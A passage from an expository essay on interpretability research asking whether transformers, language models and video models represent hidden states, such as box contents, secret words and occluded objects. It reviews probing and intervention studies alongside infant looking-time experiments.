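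In this example each correction is 0.6 times the size of the one after it. That factor depends only on how often the ball changes box. For Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues derived the corresponding factor from the process, and the network's attention to earlier tokens faded at nearly that rate. They also predicted that the network would need two attention heads (separate units that each take their own weighted sum) if the process is less likely to stay in its current hidden state than to move to any particular one of the others. An observation then counts alternately for and against a state as it ages, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head performed worse on such processes, and those with two learned the predicted pattern. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it concerns how the network builds the belief as well as whether someone can read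 it off.

### Several hidden things at once

A scene usually has more than one hidden part. A host may wonder what is in the suitcase, who is upstairs and whether it is raining. If each question has three possible answers, a single belief state needs a probability for each of the 27 combinations. When the answers are independent, the host can instead keep three separate lists of three probabilities.

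*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. The experiment ran five three-state processes side by side and used 432 tokens, each standing for one combination of the five outputs. The network received only the token's number, which gave no indication that the token combined several outputs. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or 10 in total.

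Before training, the network's activations were spread over about 100 dimensions. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, so a change in one hardly affected the others. A larger network with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results, so a lack of space does not fully explain why the network used so few.

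The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate beliefs about the five processes inaccurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, but a token that fits badly with the observer's beliefs about one process is more likely to be random, and a random token carries no information about any of the processes. The best beliefs about the five processes therefore depend on one another. Even so, the networks first settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, the network stayed close to representing the processes separately, while networks trained with more noise later moved to larger representations that predicted better.

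ADEPT's designers chose by hand to use separate variables for the parts of a situation instead of one variable for the whole. These transformers learned to represent the parts separately through predictive training alone. However, the experiment always had five processes, all of them present, so it did not test whether a network can learn that a suitcase may contain one object, several or none, which an open-universe model can represent.

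In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied two hidden processes that each take the other's output as input, as in a conversation. They proved that an observer who receives both outputs can still keep a separate belief about each process, provided the processes start out independent. Probes on a transformer trained on such data recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

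They also replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. Bayes' rule gives what the network should then predict if it uses the new belief and keeps the old one about the other process. Replacing the belief closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one given by Bayes' rule. When the researchers moved the belief only part of the way, the prediction also moved part of the way, as one would expect if the network calculates with the belief and has not just memorised cases.

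Some of their other results call for caution. With the roles of the two processes swapped, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before any training, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a network has learned something. Interventions also worked poorly when one of the processes was of a third type. They closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, and in the fourth they moved the network's prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues do not yet know why.

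In another experiment, transformers formed larger representations when one of the two outputs was hidden during training. An observer's separate beliefs about the pair took up about 8 dimensions when both outputs were visible, but hiding either one entangled the beliefs and raised the number to about 22. In the transformers, 16 dimensions on average accounted for 95% of the variation when both outputs were visible, compared with 27 or 28 when one was hidden.

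### Differences that never matter to the observer

An optimal predictor needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different observations. Suppose every film in a training set showed a suitcase but ended before anyone opened it, and the contents never affected the suitcase's weight, sound or smell. A film with a sock in the suitcase would then have the same possible continuations as one with an apple in it. A model could predict both optimally without representing the contents.

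Real training data is rarely so extreme. If some suitcases open and others stay shut, and nothing shows in advance which will open, the model has to keep track of the contents of all of them. It will then hold information even about a suitcase that never opens, because it learned from others that did. But the benefit of tracking contents depends on how often they show up later. If only one suitcase in a million ever opens, a model that ignores contents predicts almost as well on average, so training does little to correct it.

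### Different hidden causes, same predictions

Even when prediction requires a latent variable, it does not settle what that variable stands for. As Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. The two-box example has several such alternatives:

- The ball could also be red or blue, with no effect on the sensor. This doubles the number of hidden states and changes no prediction.
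- The latent variable could be where the ball was at the last reading, or where it is after it may have moved. After two "left" readings, the probability of the left box is 0.89 for the first and 0.74 for the second, but both lead to a 0.64 chance of another "left". A simple formula converts one into the other, so a probe would find both equally well.
- There could be no ball at all, only a faulty sensor that drifts between favouring "left" and favouring "right". With the same probabilities, it would produce the same readings.

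Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest of the descriptions that predict equally well. That description would leave out the ball's colour, even if the real ball has one. It would not distinguish a moving ball from a faulty sensor, because the mathematics is the same for both. Separate parts of a network also don't have to correspond to separate things in the world. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, however the process came about.

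In some models, the latent variables are not causes in any ordinary sense. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into a picture step by step. The noise is a latent variable, but nothing in a photographed scene corresponds to it.

This limits Byrnes's explanation of why a model comes to match the world. Predictive training favours models whose structure fits the observations, but if two accounts fit equally well, training on those observations gives no reason to prefer the true one. People learning about socks, by contrast, can often get observations that distinguish the accounts, by opening the suitcase or by taking the sensor apart to look for a ball.

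### Good predictions from a bad map

The argument for belief states also assumes optimal prediction, but real networks predict well without being optimal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how much this can matter with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Perfect next-move prediction in this game would require knowing exactly which columns are full. But if each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

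In their main experiment, they turned taxi rides in Manhattan into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Almost 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and the transformers usually found the shortest route. Probes also suggested that the activations encoded the taxi's current location.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated the city consistently. Two routes that lead to the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, while routes to different intersections should differ in at least some of the journeys they allow, perhaps only several turns later. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. This weakness also made the networks' navigation break down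 when the researchers added detours.

Vafa and co-authors ran a related test on planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about forces, reasoning that how a model generalises from a few examples will show what it already represents. A model that represented gravity as Isaac Newton described it should have learned to predict the forces easily, but this model's predictions fit a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data and a network the size of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. That paper compares predicting orbits accurately without representing forces to the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits before Newton explained them.

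The two failures differ in kind. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces can predict the same orbits, so a network that learned only the shapes of orbits may still have distinguished every history it needed to for its task. It lacked the explanation based on forces, which prediction did not require. The taxi networks lacked information that was relevant to their task but seldom made a difference on the rides in their training data. A language model could make the same kind of mistake about the contents of a suitcase if a story referred back to them in an unusual way.

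### From small networks to large language models

The transformers in the belief-state experiments were tiny, and the processes had a handful of hidden states. For natural language, a complete belief state would have far more dimensions than a network has room for. If a large model holds one at all, it must be compressed. Researchers also can't calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of its hidden states.

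One solution is to give a pretrained language model artificial data as a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models had probably not encountered them before. The language model had to work out from the prompt both how the hidden Markov model behaves and which state it is in.

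The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For many of the processes, next-letter predictions could not fully account for this accuracy. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations for one belief state with those for another, the models' predictions shifted to fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

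Part of the high R² has a simpler explanation, presumably that a model's activations contain a record of recent letters. The researchers also gave the models letters from simplified processes with little or no memory, and calculated what an observer would have believed if those letters had come from the original process. Probes could often recover much of this belief too, though R² was higher for the original process in most settings. It is also unclear whether the models use the inserted belief for anything beyond the next letter.

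Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from similar experiments. They conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a limited window of recent observations and do not carry out the full belief update. They compared 12 open models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and examined the activations of one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, in detail. The correct belief state was easy to read from its activations. But of the simpler methods they compared, the one whose internal quantities most strongly affected the model's predictions used only a short window, such as the last four observations.

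They also found clear cases of information that a model holds but does not use. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief state well, yet even replacing all the activations at one layer and position did not shift the predictions as it should have. The same thing happened in the earliest layers of Qwen-3-1.7B when the hidden state changed slowly. An intervention is therefore needed to check whether a model uses the information that a probe recovers.

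The two papers' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Balcells and colleagues also found that their models predicted only about as well as a method that uses a few recent letters, typically three to five for the largest model, although that model's activations contained enough information to do better. A method that uses only recent observations can come very close to the correct belief if the hidden state changes often. In the two-box example, a predictor that uses only the last two readings estimates the probability of the next one to within about 0.04. It still has to combine those readings into something like a probability for where the ball is. The first stage that Piotrowski and colleagues found in small transformers is similar to such a method, since it sums over past tokens with weights that fade gradually instead of cutting off after a fixed number of tokens.

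The difference between a window and a full update matters more for an object in a closed container than for the ball. Old readings of the ball soon lose their value because it keeps moving, but a sock stays in a suitcase until someone takes it out, and the sentence in which the guest packed it may be hundreds of words back. A model that always relied on the last few words would lose track of the sock, even if that approach worked well for the ball.

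In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in ordinary text without knowing in advance what the hidden states might be. He used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. He searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, because beliefs about three or more possibilities would form such a shape.

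Levinson found 13 candidate shapes. If such a shape represents a mixture of possibilities, the position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least some of the data, and none of three comparison groups made from randomly chosen features did. In one of the five, the corners seemed to correspond to text in the first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards this group's corners also changed the model's text more reliably than doing so with any other group, though the margin over the best random group was small. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because nobody knows what the correct beliefs about ordinary text would be. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing texts in which they control the hidden facts, such as short descriptions of what people put into boxes and take out.

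## Do language models track what is inside a box?

The best-known test of this kind is the box task, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each text begins by listing the contents of seven boxes. Up to twelve sentences then describe objects being put into boxes, taken out, or moved between boxes. In one item, Box 2 starts with a guitar and Box 6 with a glass and a knife. The glass goes to Box 4, and later the guitar goes to Box 6. After two more changes to other boxes, the text stops at the words "Box 6", and the model should complete the sentence by listing the guitar and the knife.

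The text names every object, so none is hidden in the way the sock was hidden from the host. Only the final contents of each box are hidden. The text never mentions the guitar and the knife together or states that Box 2 is now empty. In a harder version, the text describes moving "the contents of Box 2" without naming them, so a model has to work out what was in the box to know what moved.

Kim and Schuster picked the objects at random from a list of 100 so that a model could not use general knowledge to guess what a box holds, as it could guess that a suitcase holds clothes. They also left out any instruction to empty a box, because that instruction alone would reveal the answer.

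### Why an early result looked better than it was

These precautions were a response to earlier work. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) trained probes on two early language models, BART and T5. The models read a description of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The probes used the models' activations to identify the contents of about 75% of the beakers correctly. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the models represented both the situation and the words.

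Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that the contents of most beakers were easy to predict. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 63% of the tested beakers still had their original contents. Many of the others were empty, often because the text had just said to drain them. These two groups made up 87.6% of the cases, and the probe was correct on 86.8% of them. On the remaining cases, which required following a change, it was correct 3.1% of the time.

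The models of early 2023 varied widely on the box task. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained mainly on ordinary text, mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5, a later model, did clearly better than informed guessing, and after seven changes to a box it still gave the full contents correctly in over a quarter of cases. GPT-4 did considerably better still. The GPT-3.5 models had also been trained on large amounts of code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this helped because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found a similar benefit in open models.

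### How a model finds the right object

Correct answers do not show how a model arrives at them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined this in Llama-7B with a simplified task in which nothing moves. A text such as "The sock is in Box F, the apple is in Box Q" continues through seven boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". The model finds the next word in four steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

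1. At the first "F", the network gathers information about that part of the text, including its position in the list.
2. At the "F" in the question, it looks back to the first "F" and copies the position.
3. At the final word, "the", it copies the position from the "F" in the question.
4. It uses the position to find "sock" in the list and makes that word more probable as the next one.

Until the last step, the network passes along the object's position in the list, not its identity. The four groups of attention heads involved contain only 72 heads in total. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, accuracy stayed at the whole model's 66%, compared with 14% for guessing.

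Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar process in larger models, using stories about opaque containers. In one story, a character fills a container with beer and another fills a second container with coffee, and the correct answer to the question that follows is "coffee". The researchers took activations from the end of a different story, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink named, and inserted them at the same point in the original run.

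The model should have answered "tea" if the inserted activations carried that word, and "beer", the drink named first in the original story, if they carried only the position. Llama-3-70B answered "beer" when the researchers swapped the activations in layers 34 to 52 and "tea" when they swapped them after layer 56. The model therefore holds a pointer to the drink in its middle layers and the word for the drink in its later layers.

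Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would produce this arrangement. A model processes a story before it receives any questions, and marking useful information to find later would take less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models find an object through the word it was paired with or a pointer to the object's own name, as well as by its position.

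### No running inventory

Prakash and colleagues' box texts involved no changes, so they left open what happens when objects move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts with up to twelve changes to examine whether a model updates its record of all the boxes as it reads, or works out the contents of one box when asked about it.

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code. One set of probes was trained to predict which box, if any, each object was in. Another was trained to predict only whether each object was in the box the question was about. Most of the 100 possible objects never appear in a given text, so a probe can score well by labeling them all absent. For this reason, they also calculated accuracy for just the objects that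 the text mentioned.

By that measure, the probes for all the boxes scored below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the box in question scored nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A third set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. So at that point the model had information about which objects were in the story, but it had worked out the contents of only one box.

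To check whether the model stored the boxes' contents elsewhere, Tang and colleagues probed the other words of the question and the full stop before it, but the last word gave the best results. Probes on the sentences that described the changes also failed to recover the updated contents of the boxes involved. The researchers found no sign that the model works through the changes in order once it reaches the question, with early layers representing the box's earlier contents and later layers its final contents. Instead, the model appears to collect the relevant objects from across the text at the same time.

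Larger models may do more than this. The probe for all the boxes gave similar results on Llama-3.1-70B, but Tang and colleagues probed both models on texts without worked examples, and neither model answers reliably in that format. Without them, Llama gave the full contents correctly between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on the number of changes. With two worked examples, it was correct 91% of the time after one change and 57% after seven. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. The results are good evidence against a simple, readable inventory in these two models, but they do not rule one out in other language models.

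A prompt that ends in "contains the" leaves no natural way to answer that a box is empty, and many of CodeLlama's errors involved empty boxes. Tang and colleagues left empty boxes out of most of their experiments, so the results also provide little evidence about how a model represents an empty box.

### A removal tag that affects every box

When a sentence puts a new object into a box, the model looks it up in much the same way as an object in the opening list. Removing an object is harder to explain, because its name is still in the text and the model has to avoid repeating it.

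Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama gave an object's name with and without a sentence removing that object. Adding a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the jar's score much less, so the jar's score fell relative to the others. This happened even when the question was about a different box, so the network seemed to treat the jar as removed from every box rather than just Box 2.

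An intervention supported this explanation. Probes could detect the removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Erasing the signal at "jar" often brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The network therefore encoded which box the jar had left, but did not use that information to answer.

In the original box task, this shortcut causes no errors because no two boxes contain objects with the same name. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the answer wrongly omitted the object.

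| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box and then puts it into another | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing of these cases, since a reader might reasonably suspect a slip and take the hat out of Box 3. That explanation doesn't apply to the two pills. The tag suppresses the word "pill", and the model has no reliable way to distinguish one pill from the other. If two guests each packed a sock and one took theirs out, a model like this could lose track of both socks. An open-universe model would not make this mistake, because it has a separate variable for each object.

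Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with the hat and the pills, which supports the view that the tag caused those failures. It worked less often for the peach, in 24% of CodeLlama's failures and 50% of Llama's. In the peach case, the model also has to track the order of events, and erasing a tag cannot fix mistakes about that order. Llama almost never lost the peach, so it must have some way of overriding the tag when the text mentions the object again.

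### People and models reading the same stories

The box task reads oddly, and few people could do it from memory. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories instead. In a typical story, Anna tidies her room, puts a postcard into a box, finds a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it into the box. The question is where one of these objects ended up. The stories are more natural than the box texts, but they are still formulaic because a program generated them by filling templates with names, objects and places.

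The researchers recruited 48 people and analysed the answers of 41 on a version that asked for the location and 43 on a version that offered a choice of two. As the stories involved more objects and places, accuracy fell from 87% to 65% when people had to supply the answer, and from 89% to 76% when they could choose. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

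A language model counted as choosing the correct continuation of a story if it gave that continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia models, a family that differ mainly in size, rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 89.6% with 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron found accuracy comparable to people's at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to 100% even on the most complex stories.

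Replacing the objects with invented words, or with unlikely objects such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not relying only on where such objects usually go.

This result seems to conflict with Kim and Schuster's finding that even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed. The results may differ partly because choosing between two continuations is easier than listing the exact contents of a box. Drożdż and Heilbron asked where an object was, which a model can answer by finding the last passage that moved the object. To say what a box contains, a model has to find every object that was put in and leave out every object that was taken out. Drożdż and Heilbron also never asked about an empty container, and their stories did not include the situations in which Tang and colleagues' removal tag causes errors.

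The models did better than people, but the two were tested under different conditions. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, while a transformer has access to the whole text when it answers. People with more time and the text in front of them would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Right answers without a stored inventory

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the models they studied work out what is in a box when a question arrives, rather than keeping a running record as they read. Each sentence leaves information in the activations at its own words, and the model later combines what it needs to answer. A shop could count its umbrellas in a similar way, by keeping every delivery note and receipt and adding them up when a customer asks. If the records are complete, this gives the same number as a running count.

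A transformer can do this because, unlike a recurrent network, it can go back to earlier tokens. People who read a story once also have to rely on memory, which may be why extra objects and places hurt their performance more than the large models'.

When CodeLlama reaches the end of a question about Box 1, its activations carry information about what is in Box 1. That information can be right or wrong, which fits the usual definition of a representation. Before the question, the activations carry information about events, such as a watch going into Box 1 and an apple joining it. Together these events determine what is in the box, but Tang and colleagues found no state at that stage that represented the contents as a whole.

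One could still say that the model represents the contents before it is asked about them, in the sense that it has what it needs to work them out. People use "believe" this way when they say that someone believes zebras do not wear raincoats, even if that person has never thought about it. But this claim is weaker than saying that the model keeps a latent variable for each box and updates it with every sentence. Byrnes's answer to the storage question is that a predictive model holds partial information about hidden things in its latent variables. That can be true of a language model in the weaker sense even if it is not true in the stronger one.

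If a model keeps an inventory, an engineer could find and correct an error about Box 3 before anyone asks about it. A model that gathers the answer later may contain no such error until the question arrives. Before then, the engineer could only look for causes of future errors, such as a removal tag on a word that two objects share.

### When the text leaves the contents open

In the box task, the text always determines what is in each box. The task therefore doesn't test whether a language model's activations encode a probability for each possibility when the text leaves the contents uncertain, as they are for the host.

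In Li and colleagues' theory, a text rules out some possible situations and leaves others open. They labelled a statement true if it holds in all the remaining situations, false if it holds in none of them, and unknown if it holds in only some. If a text says that the only thing in a chest is an old key, it is true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains an apple. Whether someone has eaten the apple is unknown.

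They tested this with descriptions from a text-based adventure game, in which the player has often not explored every room. For 95% to 97% of the objects and pairs of objects, the probes labeled every statement correctly. Kim and Schuster pointed out that some statements have the same answer in nearly every game, and giving the most common answer would reach 88.5%. The models' activations therefore added only modestly to the score. The label "unknown" is also coarse, because it covers both a chest that almost certainly contains the apple and one that almost certainly does not.

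A finer measure compares the probabilities the model gives to "sock" and "apple" as the next word after "The suitcase contains one". But these probabilities depend on wording as well as contents. For example, a model that gives "sock" a probability of 0.3, "apple" 0.3 and "fruit" 0.2 may represent fruit as more likely than clothing, even though "sock" and "apple" are equally probable.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a measure of this type to find the point where a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, before the answer appears in the text. The paper states that the result depends on the words chosen for the answers, so it does not directly measure what the model believes.

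Researchers could test whether a model internally represents graded uncertainty by giving it stories about chance events. In one story, Anna could roll a die out of sight and pack a sock if it lands on six and an apple otherwise, so the correct probability of a sock is one in six. Stories about coins, cards or unreliable witnesses could produce other probabilities. Researchers could then look for these values with probes and interventions, as Balcells and colleagues did for strings of letters. Their partial success with letters does not settle whether models represent graded uncertainty in ordinary text.

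### Has a model asked to think of an object settled on one?

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) considered a game in which a chatbot is asked to think of the object. They argued that the chatbot produces each answer when the question arrives, keeping it consistent with earlier answers, rather than picking an object at the start and sticking to it, as a person should. On their account, every object that fits the answers so far remains possible, although they did not claim that the network stores a list of these objects.

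In a guessing game, one proposed check is for the player to give up, ask for the object, and then have the system generate that reply again. Sometimes it will name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

This check is not quite conclusive, because chatbots usually pick each word with some randomness. A model might strongly favour an apple throughout the game and still name a pear now and then. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The researcher switches off the randomness until the final question, then switches it on for the answer. Up to that question, every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state. If the model answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, the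 difference cannot come from an earlier choice.

The model may still have a favourite number, and people disagree about whether a favourite counts as a choice. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) discusses the same puzzle with rock, paper, scissors. According to the paper, a model has made a choice only if its probabilities have collapsed onto one option, and hidden information counts as a thought only if the visible text does not fully determine it. The second condition is debatable, because the game only requires that the favourite control the later answers. A person who picks 7 every time has still picked 7, as long as they answer "no" when asked whether the number is below 5.

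Language models can represent a word before they write it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites 2025 research in which Anthropic's model Claude planned a rhyme before completing the line of poetry. Keeping a secret requires a model to maintain a representation for a whole conversation, rather than just until the end of a line.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking a model to keep a secret word while a player guessed its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five words that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

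Four open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, passed in 2% to 12% of games. The larger of the two OpenAI models among them often confirmed several words, while the smaller usually rejected them all. In a more practical version, the models played a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis, and passed 2% to 26% of the time.

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that such a system cannot keep a secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses the letter T. The right reply depends on the word, but a model that receives only the conversation has the same information in both cases, so it gives each reply with the same probability and cannot be right in both.

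The proof rules out a secret that could have been different after exactly the same conversation, but a model could still have a fixed default word. If it always settled on "cat" after a given opening, it could answer every question correctly for "cat" without ever revealing it. The low scores show that the tested models rarely did this. They may still have had a default, since a model might tend to answer "cat" when asked for its word and still say yes too readily when asked whether the word is "car".

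Performance on the test also depends on what the model can read. All four models can write out private reasoning before they reply, but in the basic version of the game Baldelli and colleagues deleted that reasoning after every turn, as many chat systems did at the time. When they kept it, the models passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman games. The best version of a short private notebook, usually under 100 tokens long, worked about as well. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue. Once the secret word is recorded, it is part of the text that the model reads at every turn, so the model can look it up much as it looks up what is in a box.

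## Do video models keep an object in their predictions once it is hidden?

When a ball in a video is hidden, a model that predicts the next frames no longer has direct evidence of where the ball is. To test what models predict in such cases, researchers use a method from developmental psychology for studying what babies, who can't be asked, expect to happen.

### A screen that swings through a box

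The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath it. He concluded that a hidden object no longer exists for them. But young babies may be unable to coordinate lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy, even if they know the toy is there. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) introduced a test that requires babies only to look.

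Twenty-one babies watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then placed a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees. In the other, which was impossible, it turned the full 180 degrees and then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with two identical stages and a one-way mirror. The babies looked longer at the impossible event. If they had forgotten the box, they should have looked longer at the 120-degree movement, because the full movement was already familiar. To check that babies do not simply prefer the larger movement, the researchers repeated the experiment with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing. The result supported the explanation that the babies remembered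 the hidden box.

Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. They show a viewer two events that are as similar as possible except that one breaks a physical rule. If the viewer reacts more strongly to that one, they take this as evidence that the viewer expected something else. To react this way in the drawbridge experiment, the babies would have had to expect both that the box was still behind the screen and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

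Psychologists still disagree about what the babies' reactions show. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, got 36 babies used to one of three screen events, then tested all of them on four. They concluded that preferences for new or familiar events determined how long the babies looked. Instead of using the drawbridge, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured babies' pupils as a screen opened on either an object or an empty place. Only the 18-month-olds showed signs of representing the hidden object, and they showed no signs of representing that a place was empty.

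### Predicting features instead of pixels

Much of the evidence about hidden objects in video models concerns V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They cut each clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and removed many of them. An encoder turned the remaining patches into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a patch contains. A predictor then used these to work out the features of the missing patches. Training reduced the error

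‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. Ē is a second encoder that supplies the right answers, and the bars mean that the error adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

Because the model predicts features, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. But the encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every patch the same features. To prevent this, training updates Ē only indirectly, by setting it to a running average of the first encoder's past settings, so Ē changes slowly.

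V-JEPA 2 is trained by prediction, but it is not a generative model in the strict sense because it outputs a single guess at the missing features and assigns no probabilities.

### Surprise as prediction error

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied violation of expectation to the first version of V-JEPA, using pairs of possible and impossible videos. The model received the opening frames of a video and predicted the features of the frames that followed. The distance between the predicted and actual features measured surprise, which should be higher for the impossible video in each pair.

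V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes, and for 66% and 62% in two other tests. Guessing would be right for 50%. Some IntPhys pairs test object permanence, for example with a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. On these pairs, a smaller version of the model averaged 86% after training, compared with 51% for untrained networks. But training did not reliably improve results on collisions or on solidity, the rule that the drawbridge breaks. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn to expect permanence from prediction alone, without the built-in assumptions about objects that ADEPT relies on.

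Models did much worse on a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), for which Bordes, Garrido and colleagues made 1,416 videos with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. On the main set, V-JEPA 2 was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for people. The first V-JEPA scored 54%, down from 98% on the original test. The models' figures are the best from several runs with different settings, but V-JEPA 2 also scored 56% on a separate set that the researchers ran only once. The researchers suspect that the greater demand on short-term memory is one reason for the drop.

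Even a high surprise score does not reveal what a model predicted. If the score rises when a screen lifts and the ball is gone, the model may have predicted a ball, or the sudden change may just have been hard to predict. The phrase "represents the hidden object" is also ambiguous, since it could mean any of these:

- A probe can recover information about the object from the network's activations.
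- The network uses that information, so that its prediction for the hidden place contains the object.
- The prediction keeps the object where it was last visible.
- The prediction lets the object move or change while it is hidden, as a real object would.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and later studies measure them separately.

### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden part

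Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden region itself. They drew simple scenes of a ball moving in a straight line. At a chosen moment, they removed the strip of the image along the ball's path from the encoder's input, left the rest of the frame visible, and had the predictor fill in the strip.

Xie and Alanwar also made two complete versions of each video. In one, the ball carries on through the strip, and in the other it vanishes. The two are identical everywhere else, so nothing in the visible part of the frame shows which one is correct. They ran the encoder on both versions and checked which version's features were closer to the prediction. They reported the share of the 60 scenes in which the version with the ball was closer.

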